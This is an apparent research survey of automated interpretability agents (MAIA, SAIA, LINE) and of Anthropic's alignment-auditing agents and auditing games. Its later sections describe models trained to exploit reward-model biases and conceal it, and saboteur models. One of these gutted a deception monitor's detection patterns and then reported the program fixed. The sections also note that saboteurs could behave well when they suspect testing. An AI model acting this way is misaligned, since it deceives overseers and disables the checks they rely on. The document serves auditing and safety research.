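The team removed or replaced some of MAIA's tools to see which ones it needed, testing it on the neurons that the experts had also labelled. On average, MAIA did worse with only exemplars or only generated images than with both. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that it works best when it starts from exemplars and then tests hypotheses on generated images. This agrees with FIND, where agents did much better when they started with some relevant inputs.

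The benefit of generated images depended on the subject model. For ResNet-152, the average for the positive images barely changed, from 3.53 when MAIA had only exemplars to 3.56 when it had images from Stable Diffusion. The average rose from 1.48 to 1.98 for DINO and from 2.34 to 3.62 for CLIP.

Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a better image generator, raised the score to 4.64 on ResNet-152 and 4.34 on CLIP, but lowered it slightly to 1.88 on DINO. The team takes this to mean that MAIA is limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them. If so, better image generators would improve MAIA without any change to its reasoning.

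However, some of the gain could come from practising on the same kind of image that the test uses, since DALL-E 3 also generated the test images. The agent can learn what activates the neuron in DALL-E's pictures, which may differ slightly from what activates it in photographs. Repeating the comparison on real photographs would show how much of the gain this explains.

### Finding neurons that rely on the background

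The strongest evidence for MAIA's experiments comes from a practical task. An image classifier can learn to rely on a spurious feature, one that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it. If most labradors in the training data are on beaches, a classifier may partly learn to recognise beaches, and it will then make mistakes on a labrador in the snow.

The team used Spawrious, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds: labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. In the training pictures, each breed tends to appear against a particular background. The test pictures change the pairings. After training on the biased set, a small classifier, ResNet-18, identified the breed correctly in 73.1% of the test pictures.

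The classifier has 512 neurons in its final layer. The team first chose 50 informative ones with L1 regularisation, which penalises the total size of a model's weights and so pushes most of them to zero. MAIA then investigated each of the 50 and labelled it "selective" if it responded to one breed regardless of setting, or "spurious" if it did not. The team told MAIA the four breeds and the possible backgrounds, but not which went together, and instructed it to answer "spurious" if in doubt.

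MAIA often tested all four breeds in several settings. If a neuron's exemplars all had the same background, MAIA checked whether the background was causing the neuron to activate. It judged 22 neurons to be selective. The team then trained a new final layer, still on biased data, that could use only these 22 neurons.

| Neurons available to the final layer | Number | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
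| All (original classifier) | 512 | 73.1% |
| First selection by L1 | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 70.5% |
| Chosen by L1 | 22 | 75.7% |
| Chosen from MILAN's captions | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's captions | 23 | 69.0% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |
| Chosen by L1, with balanced data | 147 | 83.0% |
| Chosen by L1, with balanced data | 22 | 86.5% |

MAIA's choice of neurons raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points over the original classifier. Using fewer neurons can't explain the gain, since 22 neurons chosen at random or by L1 did much worse. In the last two rows, the statistical method used 320 pictures without the bias to identify reliable neurons directly. MAIA came close to the better of these results without any such pictures. If balanced data is available, however, the simple statistical method is slightly more accurate and doesn't need an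 agent.

The comparison with GPT-4V's captions is especially useful because GPT-4V is also MAIA's backbone model. Here, GPT-4V only described each neuron's exemplars, and the researchers kept the neurons whose captions mentioned dogs but not backgrounds. Accuracy was 69.0%, no better than a random choice. This makes sense because the exemplars came from the biased data. A picture of a corgi in the jungle looks the same whether the neuron responds to the corgi or to the jungle, and only a new picture, such as a corgi on a beach, can show which one it responds to.

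The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. MAIA had to decide whether a neuron was selective, whereas GPT-4V had to caption it, and GPT-4V might have done better with a one-shot prompt containing the same question. The team also reports only one selection by MAIA. Results for random sets of 22 neurons had a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so another run could give a noticeably different result. The setting also suited MAIA's tools. An earlier version of Stable Diffusion had produced the dataset, so MAIA's test images probably looked much like the ones the classifier had learned from.

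### Searching for biases in a classifier

The same library works for a whole classifier if System returns the model's probability for one class instead of a neuron's activation. The team used this to look for biases in ResNet-152. They gave MAIA the name of an ImageNet class and asked it to find situations where the probability was unusually low even though the object was present, or where the model favoured only part of the class.

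MAIA found that the model was likely to misclassify black labradors, which suggests a bias towards yellow ones in the "labrador retriever" class, according to MIT CSAIL. It found no bias for some classes, such as flagpoles, where the model's response was much the same in all the images MAIA tried.

Rott Shaham and colleagues present this as an exploratory experiment that finds only broad kinds of failure. They give examples but don't measure how many of the reported biases are real. Anyone who wants to act on the labrador result could check it quite easily by running the classifier on photographs of black and yellow labradors.

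### Where MAIA goes wrong

The image tools often fail to follow MAIA's instructions. When told to remove an object, the editor may leave it in place, remove a different one or change the whole picture. It is particularly unreliable with unusual edits, such as replacing a person with a vase. Stable Diffusion has trouble with negative prompts like "a flagpole without a flag", and it sometimes gives a property to the wrong object. The team instructs MAIA to replace objects instead of removing them, which helps but doesn't solve the problem.

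These errors can mislead the agent. Suppose MAIA prompts for a flagpole without a flag, but the generated image includes a flag and the neuron's activation is high. MAIA may conclude that the neuron responds to poles and doesn't need the flag. GPT-4V can detect the mistake in the picture, but the team found that bad images sometimes lead it to a wrong answer.

MAIA also draws conclusions too early. In one run, it generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any of the exemplars had. It then stopped experimenting and gave a description that fitted this one image, without testing a more general label. The team calls this confirmation bias, and also lists drawing conclusions from small samples among MAIA's common mistakes.

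MAIA's instructions may make the problem worse, because they tell it to revise its hypotheses only if the latest images have higher activations than the earlier ones. But a low activation can be just as informative. If the hypothesis is "dogs" and the neuron doesn't respond to a poodle, the hypothesis is wrong or at least too broad. An agent that follows the instruction literally would ignore the poodle and give weight to the underwater scene. The paper doesn't report trying a different instruction, so it's unclear how much of the bias comes from GPT-4V and how much from the prompt.

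The separate copy of GPT-4V that describes images was meant to reduce confirmation bias. It can stop MAIA from seeing what it expects in a picture, but it doesn't control which pictures MAIA makes or when MAIA stops experimenting. The team concludes that a person still has to supervise MAIA and catch its mistakes. It also warns that if MAIA finds no problem in a model, this isn't evidence that the model has none.

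### Other backbones and later use

The team tried two other backbone models, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and the open model LLaVA-Next. Both understood the task and could write experiments, but they tended to describe the images without revising their hypotheses. They also copied examples from the manual, and both kept generating images from one example's prompt, "a dog standing on the grass". When Gemini received the result, it reported a cat lying on the grass with an activation of 14.21, although it had never made such an image. Llama-2 had similarly invented results in FIND. LLaVA-Next also often wrote code that didn't run, and it could take only one image at a time.

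Rott Shaham and colleagues released the code for labelling neurons in July 2024 and added the synthetic neurons in August. The paper's February 2025 revision still uses GPT-4V as the backbone model and reports no results with a newer one. A successor agent, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can reuse variables from earlier experiments, which MAIA cannot.

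This method is hard to use widely because every neuron needs several rounds of image generation and reasoning by a large model. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) judge that it takes too much computation to apply to all the features in a sparse autoencoder. Their system first picks out the few dozen features that a particular classification task needs, and they consider a MAIA-style agent practical for a first pass at naming those. They still want a person to check the names, because even a correctly named feature may be misleading the classifier, and noticing this takes some knowledge of the subject. For example, a correctly labelled "beach" neuron would be misleading in a classifier of dog breeds.

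## 2025: vision agents that test their own conclusions

MAIA tends to settle on an answer too early, and its successor, SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent), is meant to avoid this. SAIA has to test each conclusion on new images and goes back to experimenting if the test fails. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, including MAIA's lead author Rott Shaham, describe it in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

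SAIA answers a narrower question than MAIA. It studies a model that scores images for one concept, such as "vase", and tries to find out what else in the picture affects the score. For example, the model might score vases higher when they have flowers in them. SAIA sees only the model's scores, not its activations, so all its tools are black-box.

### How SAIA checks a conclusion

The first stage works much like MAIA, with nearly the same tools. SAIA's instructions suggest possible biases, such as the setting, the age or gender of people in the picture, and the lighting or camera angle. This stage ends when SAIA names a bias.

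The second stage tests that answer. A separate language model reads it and writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All twenty should include the object, but only the first ten should have the attribute. If SAIA's answer is that a model scores teddy bears higher in educational settings, one prompt might be for a teddy bear in a classroom and another for a teddy bear on a sofa. Flux.1-dev generates the images, and the subject model scores them.

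If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise it receives the twenty images and their scores, along with ten high-scoring photographs, and starts a new round of experiments. The instructions at this point attribute the failed hypothesis to "a fellow scientist", which may make SAIA more likely to abandon it. They also tell SAIA to look for what all the high-scoring images share, whichever group they came from.

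SAIA can repeat this for up to ten rounds but usually needs two to four. If no conclusion passes, it returns the one that best matched the model's behaviour. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3.

The team's conference poster shows a run on a model that detects suits. SAIA first concluded that the model relied on corporate settings. When it tested this, some suits in corporate settings scored low and some in other places scored high. SAIA then compared different camera angles, and male with female wearers, and concluded that the model relied on the wearer being a man. In the test of this second conclusion, the images on the poster scored 0.65 to 0.75 where SAIA expected high scores and 0.17 to 0.27 where it expected low ones.

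### A benchmark of 130 biased models

To measure how often SAIA finds the right answer, the team built 130 models with known biases. Each combines two existing networks. For a bird detector that relies on beaches, an object detector, Grounding DINO, first looks for a bird. If it finds none, the model returns a random score between 0 and 0.1. If it finds one, the image-text model SigLIP checks for a beach. With a beach, the model returns the detector's score unchanged. Without one, it returns

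(1 − α) × detector score,

where α sets the strength of the bias. The paper's own wording could also mean that the score is multiplied by α, but the poster gives this formula, and it fits the paper's statement that a higher α means a stronger bias. Suppose the detector gives a bird 0.8. On a beach, the model returns 0.8. On a city street, it returns 0.4 if α is 0.5 and 0.08 if α is 0.9. The last score is no higher than the model might give a picture without a bird.

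The 18 kinds of bias cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as an open umbrella), and whether a person in the picture is male, female, young or old. For age and gender, the face classifier FairFace replaces SigLIP. Thirty of the models reverse a common association, and the team calls these counterfactual. For example, one apron detector responds more strongly to aprons on women, and its counterpart responds more strongly to aprons on men.

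SigLIP and FairFace make mistakes, so even a correct description won't predict every score. The team therefore also tested the correct descriptions to estimate the best result an agent could get.

### SAIA against agents that don't check

The main measure, the predictiveness score, is similar to SAIA's own test. For each description, the team generated ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, and counted how many scored as predicted. SAIA's average rose over successive rounds and approached the average for the correct descriptions, for both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

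SAIA also beat three alternatives. The first was a one-shot method modelled on MILAN, and the second was a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and backbone model but no self-evaluation. The third ran ten of these agents independently and kept the description with the highest predictiveness score.

The ten-agent comparison is the most informative because it tests whether SAIA does better just by making several attempts and discarding the bad ones. The team chose the best of the ten agents' attempts by the same score it used to compare the methods. SAIA still did better, usually with fewer rounds, which suggests that seeing why a conclusion failed helped it find a better one.

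The predictiveness score favours SAIA, because SAIA doesn't normally stop until it has passed a very similar test. The team also used a measure that doesn't depend on generated images. GPT-4 compared two candidate descriptions with the correct one and chose the candidate closer in meaning. With α at 0.9, it chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative. This is a modest lead, about what one would expect if SAIA's description were clearly better for one model in five and no better or worse for the rest.

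SAIA's lead over the one-shot method was about the same as its lead over the MAIA-style agents, so experimenting without self-evaluation seems to have added little on this measure. Many of these biases are probably easy to see in the exemplars. If a bus detector's highest-scoring photographs all show red buses, a model can guess the bias without an experiment.

### Two attributes at once

The team built ten more models that each rely on two attributes. Five give a high score only when both are present, as with a wooden bench on a beach. The other five use the same pairs but need only one of the two, so a wooden bench in a city and a metal bench on a beach both score high.

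| Rule | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| AND | MAIA-style | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| OR | SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| OR | MAIA-style | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With only five models of each kind, the exact rates are very uncertain, but the difference on AND rules is large. It also makes sense given how the self-evaluation works. Suppose SAIA concludes that the model scores wooden benches higher. Its test images will include wooden benches in parks and on streets, which score low because there is no beach. The conclusion fails, and the high-scoring images point to the missing attribute.

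The same conclusion would pass the test under the OR rule, because wooden benches score high everywhere and metal benches score low unless they are on a beach. The test checks whether the attribute raises the score, and "wooden" does. It doesn't check whether something else would raise the score equally well.

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does badly on OR rules because it stops after finding one attribute. This can't be the whole explanation, since it found neither attribute in three of the five cases. For the bench model, it answered "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", and the team notes that such benches are often wooden. A description like this could therefore pass the test without naming either real attribute, because the generated park benches would mostly be wooden too. One remedy would be to make SAIA search for high-scoring images that lack the attribute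 it has found. The team proposes something similar, a branching series of experiments that forces the agent to look for further attributes.

### Unusual biases and faulty images

SAIA's descriptions were less predictive for the counterfactual models, although they still improved over the rounds. The team thinks the backbone model's expectations limit which hypotheses it considers and make it prone to confirmation bias. For example, a language model that associates ties with men may be slow to hypothesize that a tie detector responds more strongly to women.

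The image generator can have the same bias. When prompted with "a person wearing a tie", it almost always produced a man. If the tie detector scores higher when the wearer is a woman, nearly all of these images will score low, and SAIA will see no contrast unless it explicitly asks for a woman.

To see how much this matters, the team interfered with the generator while SAIA studied a tie detector that prefers men. Whenever SAIA asked for "a person", the software substituted "a man" in a set share of cases, from 0% to 100%, and "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the right answer at every setting, but it needed more rounds when most of the people were men. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one model, and SAIA could always avoid the interference by asking for a man or a woman.

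In a cruder test, the team replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with blank ones, so the generator returned unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of trials. It then typically ignored those images or edited a real photograph instead.

### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

The team then ran SAIA on two widely used models whose biases it didn't know in advance. CLIP measures how well an image matches a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". YOLOv8 detects objects, and the team used a version trained for self-driving cars.

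SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It found that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours cyclists seen from behind or at 45 degrees. According to the team, nobody had documented these biases before.

SAIA based these conclusions partly on generated images, so the team checked them on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table gives the average score with the attribute, then without it.

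| Model and concept | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences are in the expected direction, which the team calls strong support for the findings. For CLIP, though, the differences are smaller on real photographs, and the one for wine glasses nearly disappears. The teacher result is also less surprising than it sounds, because a classroom is good evidence that an adult is a teacher, and a model that matches pictures to words should probably make some use of that evidence.

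The pedestrian result would matter more in practice, because a car has to detect people who cross outside crosswalks. The difference on real photographs is also very large, but photographs of people away from crosswalks may differ in other ways, such as the people being further from the camera. SAIA's full description on the poster was "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", which combines a pose with a place. Adding and removing the crosswalk in the same photograph would show how much of the effect is due to the crosswalk.

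### When the agent marks its own work

SAIA uses an image generator both to develop a hypothesis and to test it, so an error in the generator could affect both. If every generated classroom contains an adult standing at a board, SAIA might attribute the effect of the adult to the classroom, and the self-evaluation would support that conclusion. The language model that writes the test prompts may also share SAIA's assumptions. The paper's appendix lists a different generator, DALL-E 3, for the final comparison with other methods. This reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it if both generators have the same biases.

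*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a shared generator can inflate a score. LINE labels neurons in vision models by a fixed procedure, so it isn't an agent in the way MAIA and SAIA are. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives a list of concepts with the neuron's average activation for each and proposes a new concept. LINE then generates five images of that concept, measures the neuron's activation and adds the result to the list. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, the concept with the highest activation becomes the label. For one neuron, the list began with "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62), and in the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46.

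The team evaluated the labels on a benchmark that measures how often a generated image of the concept activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does. The benchmark and LINE both generate images with Stable Diffusion XL. LINE scored 0.95. When LINE used Flux instead, its score fell to 0.93, still well above the best competing method's 0.84. The shared generator therefore accounted for only a small part of LINE's lead.

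The results were less encouraging in a test on real photographs, which measured the correlation between the neuron's activation and the label's fit to each photograph. Changing the generator made almost no difference (0.047 against 0.046). Skipping the ten rounds of refinement and keeping the best label from LINE's starting list also made little difference to the correlation (0.045), though it lowered the benchmark score on generated images from 0.95 to 0.90. Zaigrajew and colleagues think refinement helped so little on real photographs because LINE looks for the highest activations, which the benchmark also rewards, whereas the correlation depends on the whole range of activations.

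These averages may understate the risk for SAIA. A generator that draws nearly every tie on a man has little effect on tests of most concepts, but a large effect on tests of a tie detector with a gender bias. The most direct safeguard is to check the final conclusion on real photographs, as the team did for CLIP and YOLOv8.

### Checking labels without an agent

Several other systems from 2026 also test their labels, but most follow a fixed procedure. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps only neurons that respond much more strongly to some images than to most others. It groups each neuron's exemplars by appearance and uses CLIP to choose likely concepts for each group from a list. It then generates images of each concept and counts how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the dataset does. For one neuron, the exemplars suggested both a poor label,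 "small round beards", and a good one, "curly dense coat", whose generated images activated the neuron 26% and 98% of the time, respectively.

On the classifier ResNet-50, the average rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the one-shot method that had nearly matched MAIA. However, the system discards every label with a below-average rate and then recalculates the average, which would raise any method's average. Without this verification step, the rate was 72.9%, so about half of the lead comes from discarding labels that scored badly on the same measure. The 86.3% figure shows that the remaining labels are reliable but doesn't reflect how many neurons were left without one.

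Ji and colleagues also tested a neuron's effects, which MAIA could not do. When they ablated a neuron labelled as responding to cats' eyes, the classifier got worse mainly at recognising cats.

Generated images are less useful in specialised fields. The average rate for a model trained on satellite images was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes, partly because the generated images looked little like real satellite images. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, found a related problem when labelling SAE features. Their pipeline, which also follows fixed steps, shows a language model images with and without the feature, then tests whether the label predicts which unseen images activate the feature.

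For some labels, they generated pairs of images that were meant to differ only in the feature. On computer-generated faces, this raised the score slightly, from 65.9% with randomly chosen images to 67.2%. On microscope images of tissue, it lowered the score from 68.4% to 60.5%, and on satellite images from 69.6% to 65.2%. A generator can remove glasses without changing the face, but there is no obvious way to remove "open water" from a satellite picture of a lake. MAIA and SAIA depend on similar edits, so they would probably have the same difficulty.

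*Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applied a fixed procedure to neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, using neural networks trained to predict each neuron's responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro described what activated each neuron in a single pass, and an image generator turned the descriptions into new pictures. In area V4, these pictures pushed 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their predicted responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. One-pass descriptions can evidently pass a demanding test, at least when the test requires only strong activation.

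Like SAIA, *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in models like CLIP, but it uses image captions and a language model instead of an agent's experiments. Some researchers still use agents for labelling. Stammer and colleagues give a MAIA-style agent up to 25 rounds to name a concept and require it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with a reason based on its evidence. This takes much less work than SAIA's self-evaluation, but the agent only judges evidence it already has, whereas SAIA has to predict how images it hasn't seen will score, and those predictions can turn out wrong.

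## 2025: agents that audit language models with implanted behaviours

SAIA looked for biases in vision models, and in 2025 Anthropic built agents to look for misbehaviour in language models. The company calls this kind of investigation an alignment audit. An audit might check whether a model flatters its users or secretly pursues a goal of its own. When an audit finds nothing, it is hard to know whether the model is safe or the audit was poor. Researchers can test an audit by playing an auditing game, in which one team trains a hidden objective into a model and another team tries to find it.

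### The game with human auditors

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which four teams of people played this game. Developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that scores its replies during training. The reward model can mistakenly give high scores to replies that aren't good. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score highly.

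*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of training. In the first, the model learned from documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but one was to avoid advising people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

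Some of the resulting behaviours are easy to notice, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. But the auditor wins only by finding what the behaviours have in common, which is that the model has learned about the reward model's biases and exploits them.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the same objective into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Their model also acted on five preferences that they had left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits.

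One method in the original game was to look at which SAE features were active at the marker that opens the model's reply. Researchers found a feature there for reward-model bias, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, but the SAE's training data had included the documents about the invented study. The auditors could also get clues without white-box tools. When they had the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases.

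Sheshadri and colleagues tried an SAE that had not been trained on the documents. Among the 20 strongest features at the same marker, they found one that activated wherever their model exploited a bias, such as when it recommended a film or urged the user to vote. But in the original Llama model, this feature responded mainly to technical text, such as chemistry terms. An auditor who saw only a label like "technical content" would probably have ignored it. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they say they can't tell whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

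### Three auditing agents

A person can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Skilled auditors are also scarce and differ in ability, so a few human teams can't show reliably whether a tool helps. An agent can start the same game from the same state as often as needed, so researchers can compare its success rate with and without a tool. This was one reason for Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). The other was that each new model needs an audit, and audits take a lot of researchers' time.

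The report presents three agents, each with its own task:

- **The investigator** looks for the cause of a model's misbehaviour. It can chat with the subject model, see which features are active on a prompt and, where the researchers allow it, search the training data.
- **The evaluation agent** starts from a written description of one behaviour and builds a test for it. It designs the test, writes the code, runs it and analyses the results.
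- **The red-teaming agent** gets no description. It holds hundreds of conversations with the subject model in parallel and looks for anything worrying.

Only the investigator uses white-box tools, so it is the closest of the three to agents like MAIA, though it studies a whole model's behaviour rather than a single component.

The team tested the evaluation agent on models with implanted behaviours. Boyer (2025) explains in a reading-group presentation of the same title that there were ten possible behaviours, and that the agent's test had to distinguish a model with a given behaviour from an ordinary one. It did so in 88% of runs. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which makes sense, since a test with a few dozen prompts may never trigger a behaviour that appears once in a thousand replies.

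The red-teaming agent found seven of ten implanted behaviours. With only ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The agent also produces many transcripts that might be concerning, and a person has to read them to decide which ones are.

### One investigation

The investigator played the game from Marks and colleagues. In one example, its interpretability tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

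Anthropic also published the full log of an investigation that used only chat and data search. The log has 781 turns, most of them a message from the agent or a single tool call. The agent knew that the model had a deliberate flaw and that the last stage of the model's training had used a reward model. It created a file for its notes, said hello to the model and asked it to describe itself.

The agent spent roughly the first hundred turns asking about different topics and listing anything odd. By turn 30, it hypothesized that the reward model had given the subject model a commercial bias. That could explain why the subject model promoted bottled water and suggested that people open several bank accounts, but it doesn't explain why the model also added atomic numbers to the names of chemical elements.

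At turn 126, the agent searched the training data and found more than 175 passages that matched the behaviours, along with the invented Oxford study. By turn 132, it had dropped the commercial explanation and concluded that the model had learned the behaviours from fictional research.

This was nearly the answer, but the agent continued for almost 650 more turns. Some of these turns were useful. At turn 606, for example, the agent searched the training data by meaning and found more than 25 further behaviours. But at turn 738, it noticed the same habits in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting. It reasoned that no study of reward models would cover such subjects, so the cause had to be something larger.

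That inference was mistaken, because a model that has learned to encourage voting can do it in a conversation about sewing without having read any document that mentions both. The agent nevertheless concluded, with 95% confidence, that the behaviours came from a coordinated mass of fabricated documents covering almost every area of knowledge. A system prompt can suppress a model's ordinary habits, yet one of the agent's main arguments was that the model must have learned these behaviours from such documents because system prompts could suppress all of them.

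The final report lists 139 behaviours, although the invented study had only 52 preferences. Some entries are common faults of chat models, such as giving several examples when one would do. Others, such as "complete learnability", aren't behaviours. The report also doesn't mention the model's hidden objective, which was to get high scores from a reward model.

### How often the investigator won

Single investigations succeeded 13% of the time under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Running many investigations in parallel and having another agent combine their findings raised the rate to 42%. In its short summary, Anthropic says only that its agent succeeds 42% of the time, without mentioning that this rate comes from combined investigations.

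To win, the agent's report had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited mistakes in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later adapted the grading for a new version of the test. They count a report as a win if it names the Oxford study or identifies training data that describes the biases. The 781-turn investigation would win by that standard despite its inflated conclusion. An agent can therefore win by finding the key evidence even if the rest of its explanation is wrong.

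The grading could also be too strict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the 2025 grader gave too little credit to reports that relied on evidence from the model's internals rather than its training data. This may have made the interpretability tools look less useful than they were.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the team developed and tested the investigator on this one game. It took steps against overfitting but warns that the results may not carry over to other models. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), has since provided 56 models for tests of this kind, covering 14 hidden behaviours.

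### Fixed ideas and lost threads

The investigator's main weakness was fixing on its first hypotheses. MAIA had done the same with its underwater scene, but the problem is worse in an auditing game, where each symptom suggests a different plausible cause. An agent that first notices the bottled water may spend the whole investigation looking for other kinds of advertising, finding only examples that support its theory and never asking for a recipe or a piece of code.

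Pooling helps because separate investigators tend to focus on different symptoms. Suppose one blames advertising, a second blames bad recipes and a third blames careless programming. No single theory explains all three symptoms, so a reader who compares the reports has a reason to look for a common cause.

Some of the gain also comes from having more attempts. If each investigation succeeds 13% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

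1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

A pool of ten reports would therefore contain the right answer about three quarters of the time. But the agent that combines them isn't told which one is right, and it could easily choose a wrong answer that several of them share.

The investigator also had trouble keeping track of its work over a long investigation. Anthropic notes that people don't usually struggle with this, which makes the agent a less reliable stand-in for a human auditor. A tool that fails to help the agent might still help a person who can remember what it showed earlier.

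### Reading the cause from the model's internals

Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and search of the training data were both key to winning. Their contributions are hard to separate, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the 2025 agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the subject model but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The researchers worry that the first SAE worked mainly as a complicated way of searching those documents. In a real audit, training data that reveals the behaviour might be extremely rare or absent.

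In 2026, they repeated the game with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short passage of text. It consists of two trained copies of the subject model. The first, V, reads an activation h and writes a description, and the second, R, tries to recover h from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

so V learns to write descriptions from which R can rebuild the activation. Nothing in this measure requires the description to be true, and in practice many contain invented details. For this reason, the team looks for themes that recur across several tokens and doesn't rely on individual statements.

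The new investigator ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, partly because that model had no knowledge of the original game. The researchers trained the NLA and a new SAE on general text that excluded the Oxford documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

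In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then ran the NLA on the reply. Some of the NLA's descriptions described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The SAE could show a feature for chocolate in recipes, but it had none for the idea that connected the chocolate with the other behaviours. The purpose of the game is to find that common cause. The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the individual behaviours.

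The result is promising, but the researchers chose which layer to train the NLA on using knowledge that an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. They picked a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found the reward-model feature there. NLAs trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through often produced text about particular biases but not about reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to try several layers, and each NLA is expensive to train. The team also changed the grading to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, so the new rates aren't comparable with the 13% from 2025.

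Agents with the newer backbone model still searched narrowly. Those that could search only the first-stage training data did better than those that could search all the training data. The Oxford documents were in the first-stage data, but Sonnet searched mainly the data from later stages, apparently treating those stages as the source of misbehaviour. When it could search only the first-stage data, it looked up "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

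### Testing the audit that Anthropic uses

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. Petri, an automated red-teaming agent, produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

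He got all five right. In one transcript, a model had to repair a crashing program that monitors other AI systems for deception. It stopped the crashes by deleting the patterns the program searched for, so that the monitor would no longer detect anything, and reported that the program was fixed.

Petri's summary and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, Petri had nearly always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but the warnings disappeared when it combined thousands of results. All five models were somewhat erratic, so a few cases of deliberate sabotage hardly changed the averages. Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

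Pooling reports had helped the investigator in the earlier game, where each report already attempted a full explanation. Here, the decisive evidence was in a few transcripts, and averaging hid it. An auditing agent would do better to pass on its most serious cases in full, even when the average looks normal.

Petri uses only black-box tools, and the saboteurs did not try to avoid detection. Treutlein and colleagues say a model would be harder to catch if it sabotaged more subtly or behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

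### Audits of production models

An agent's findings are harder to check in a production model, where nobody has implanted a known behaviour for it to find. Anthropic used its agents on Claude 4 in 2025. The red-teaming agent found several behaviours described in the company's assessment of the model, including the "spiritual bliss" state, a tendency for some long conversations to drift into spiritual themes. It found this state through black-box testing. Anthropic says that the investigator agent also found notable behaviours in its models, but the findings detailed in the Claude 4 assessment came from the red-teaming agent. The evaluation agent built several of the tests that Anthropic now runs on its models.

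In the better-documented cases from 2026, agents or automatic checks sometimes noticed a behaviour, but people used the white-box tools to explain it. According to an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, researchers usually start by finding a transcript with worrying behaviour and then identifying the important SAE features active in it.

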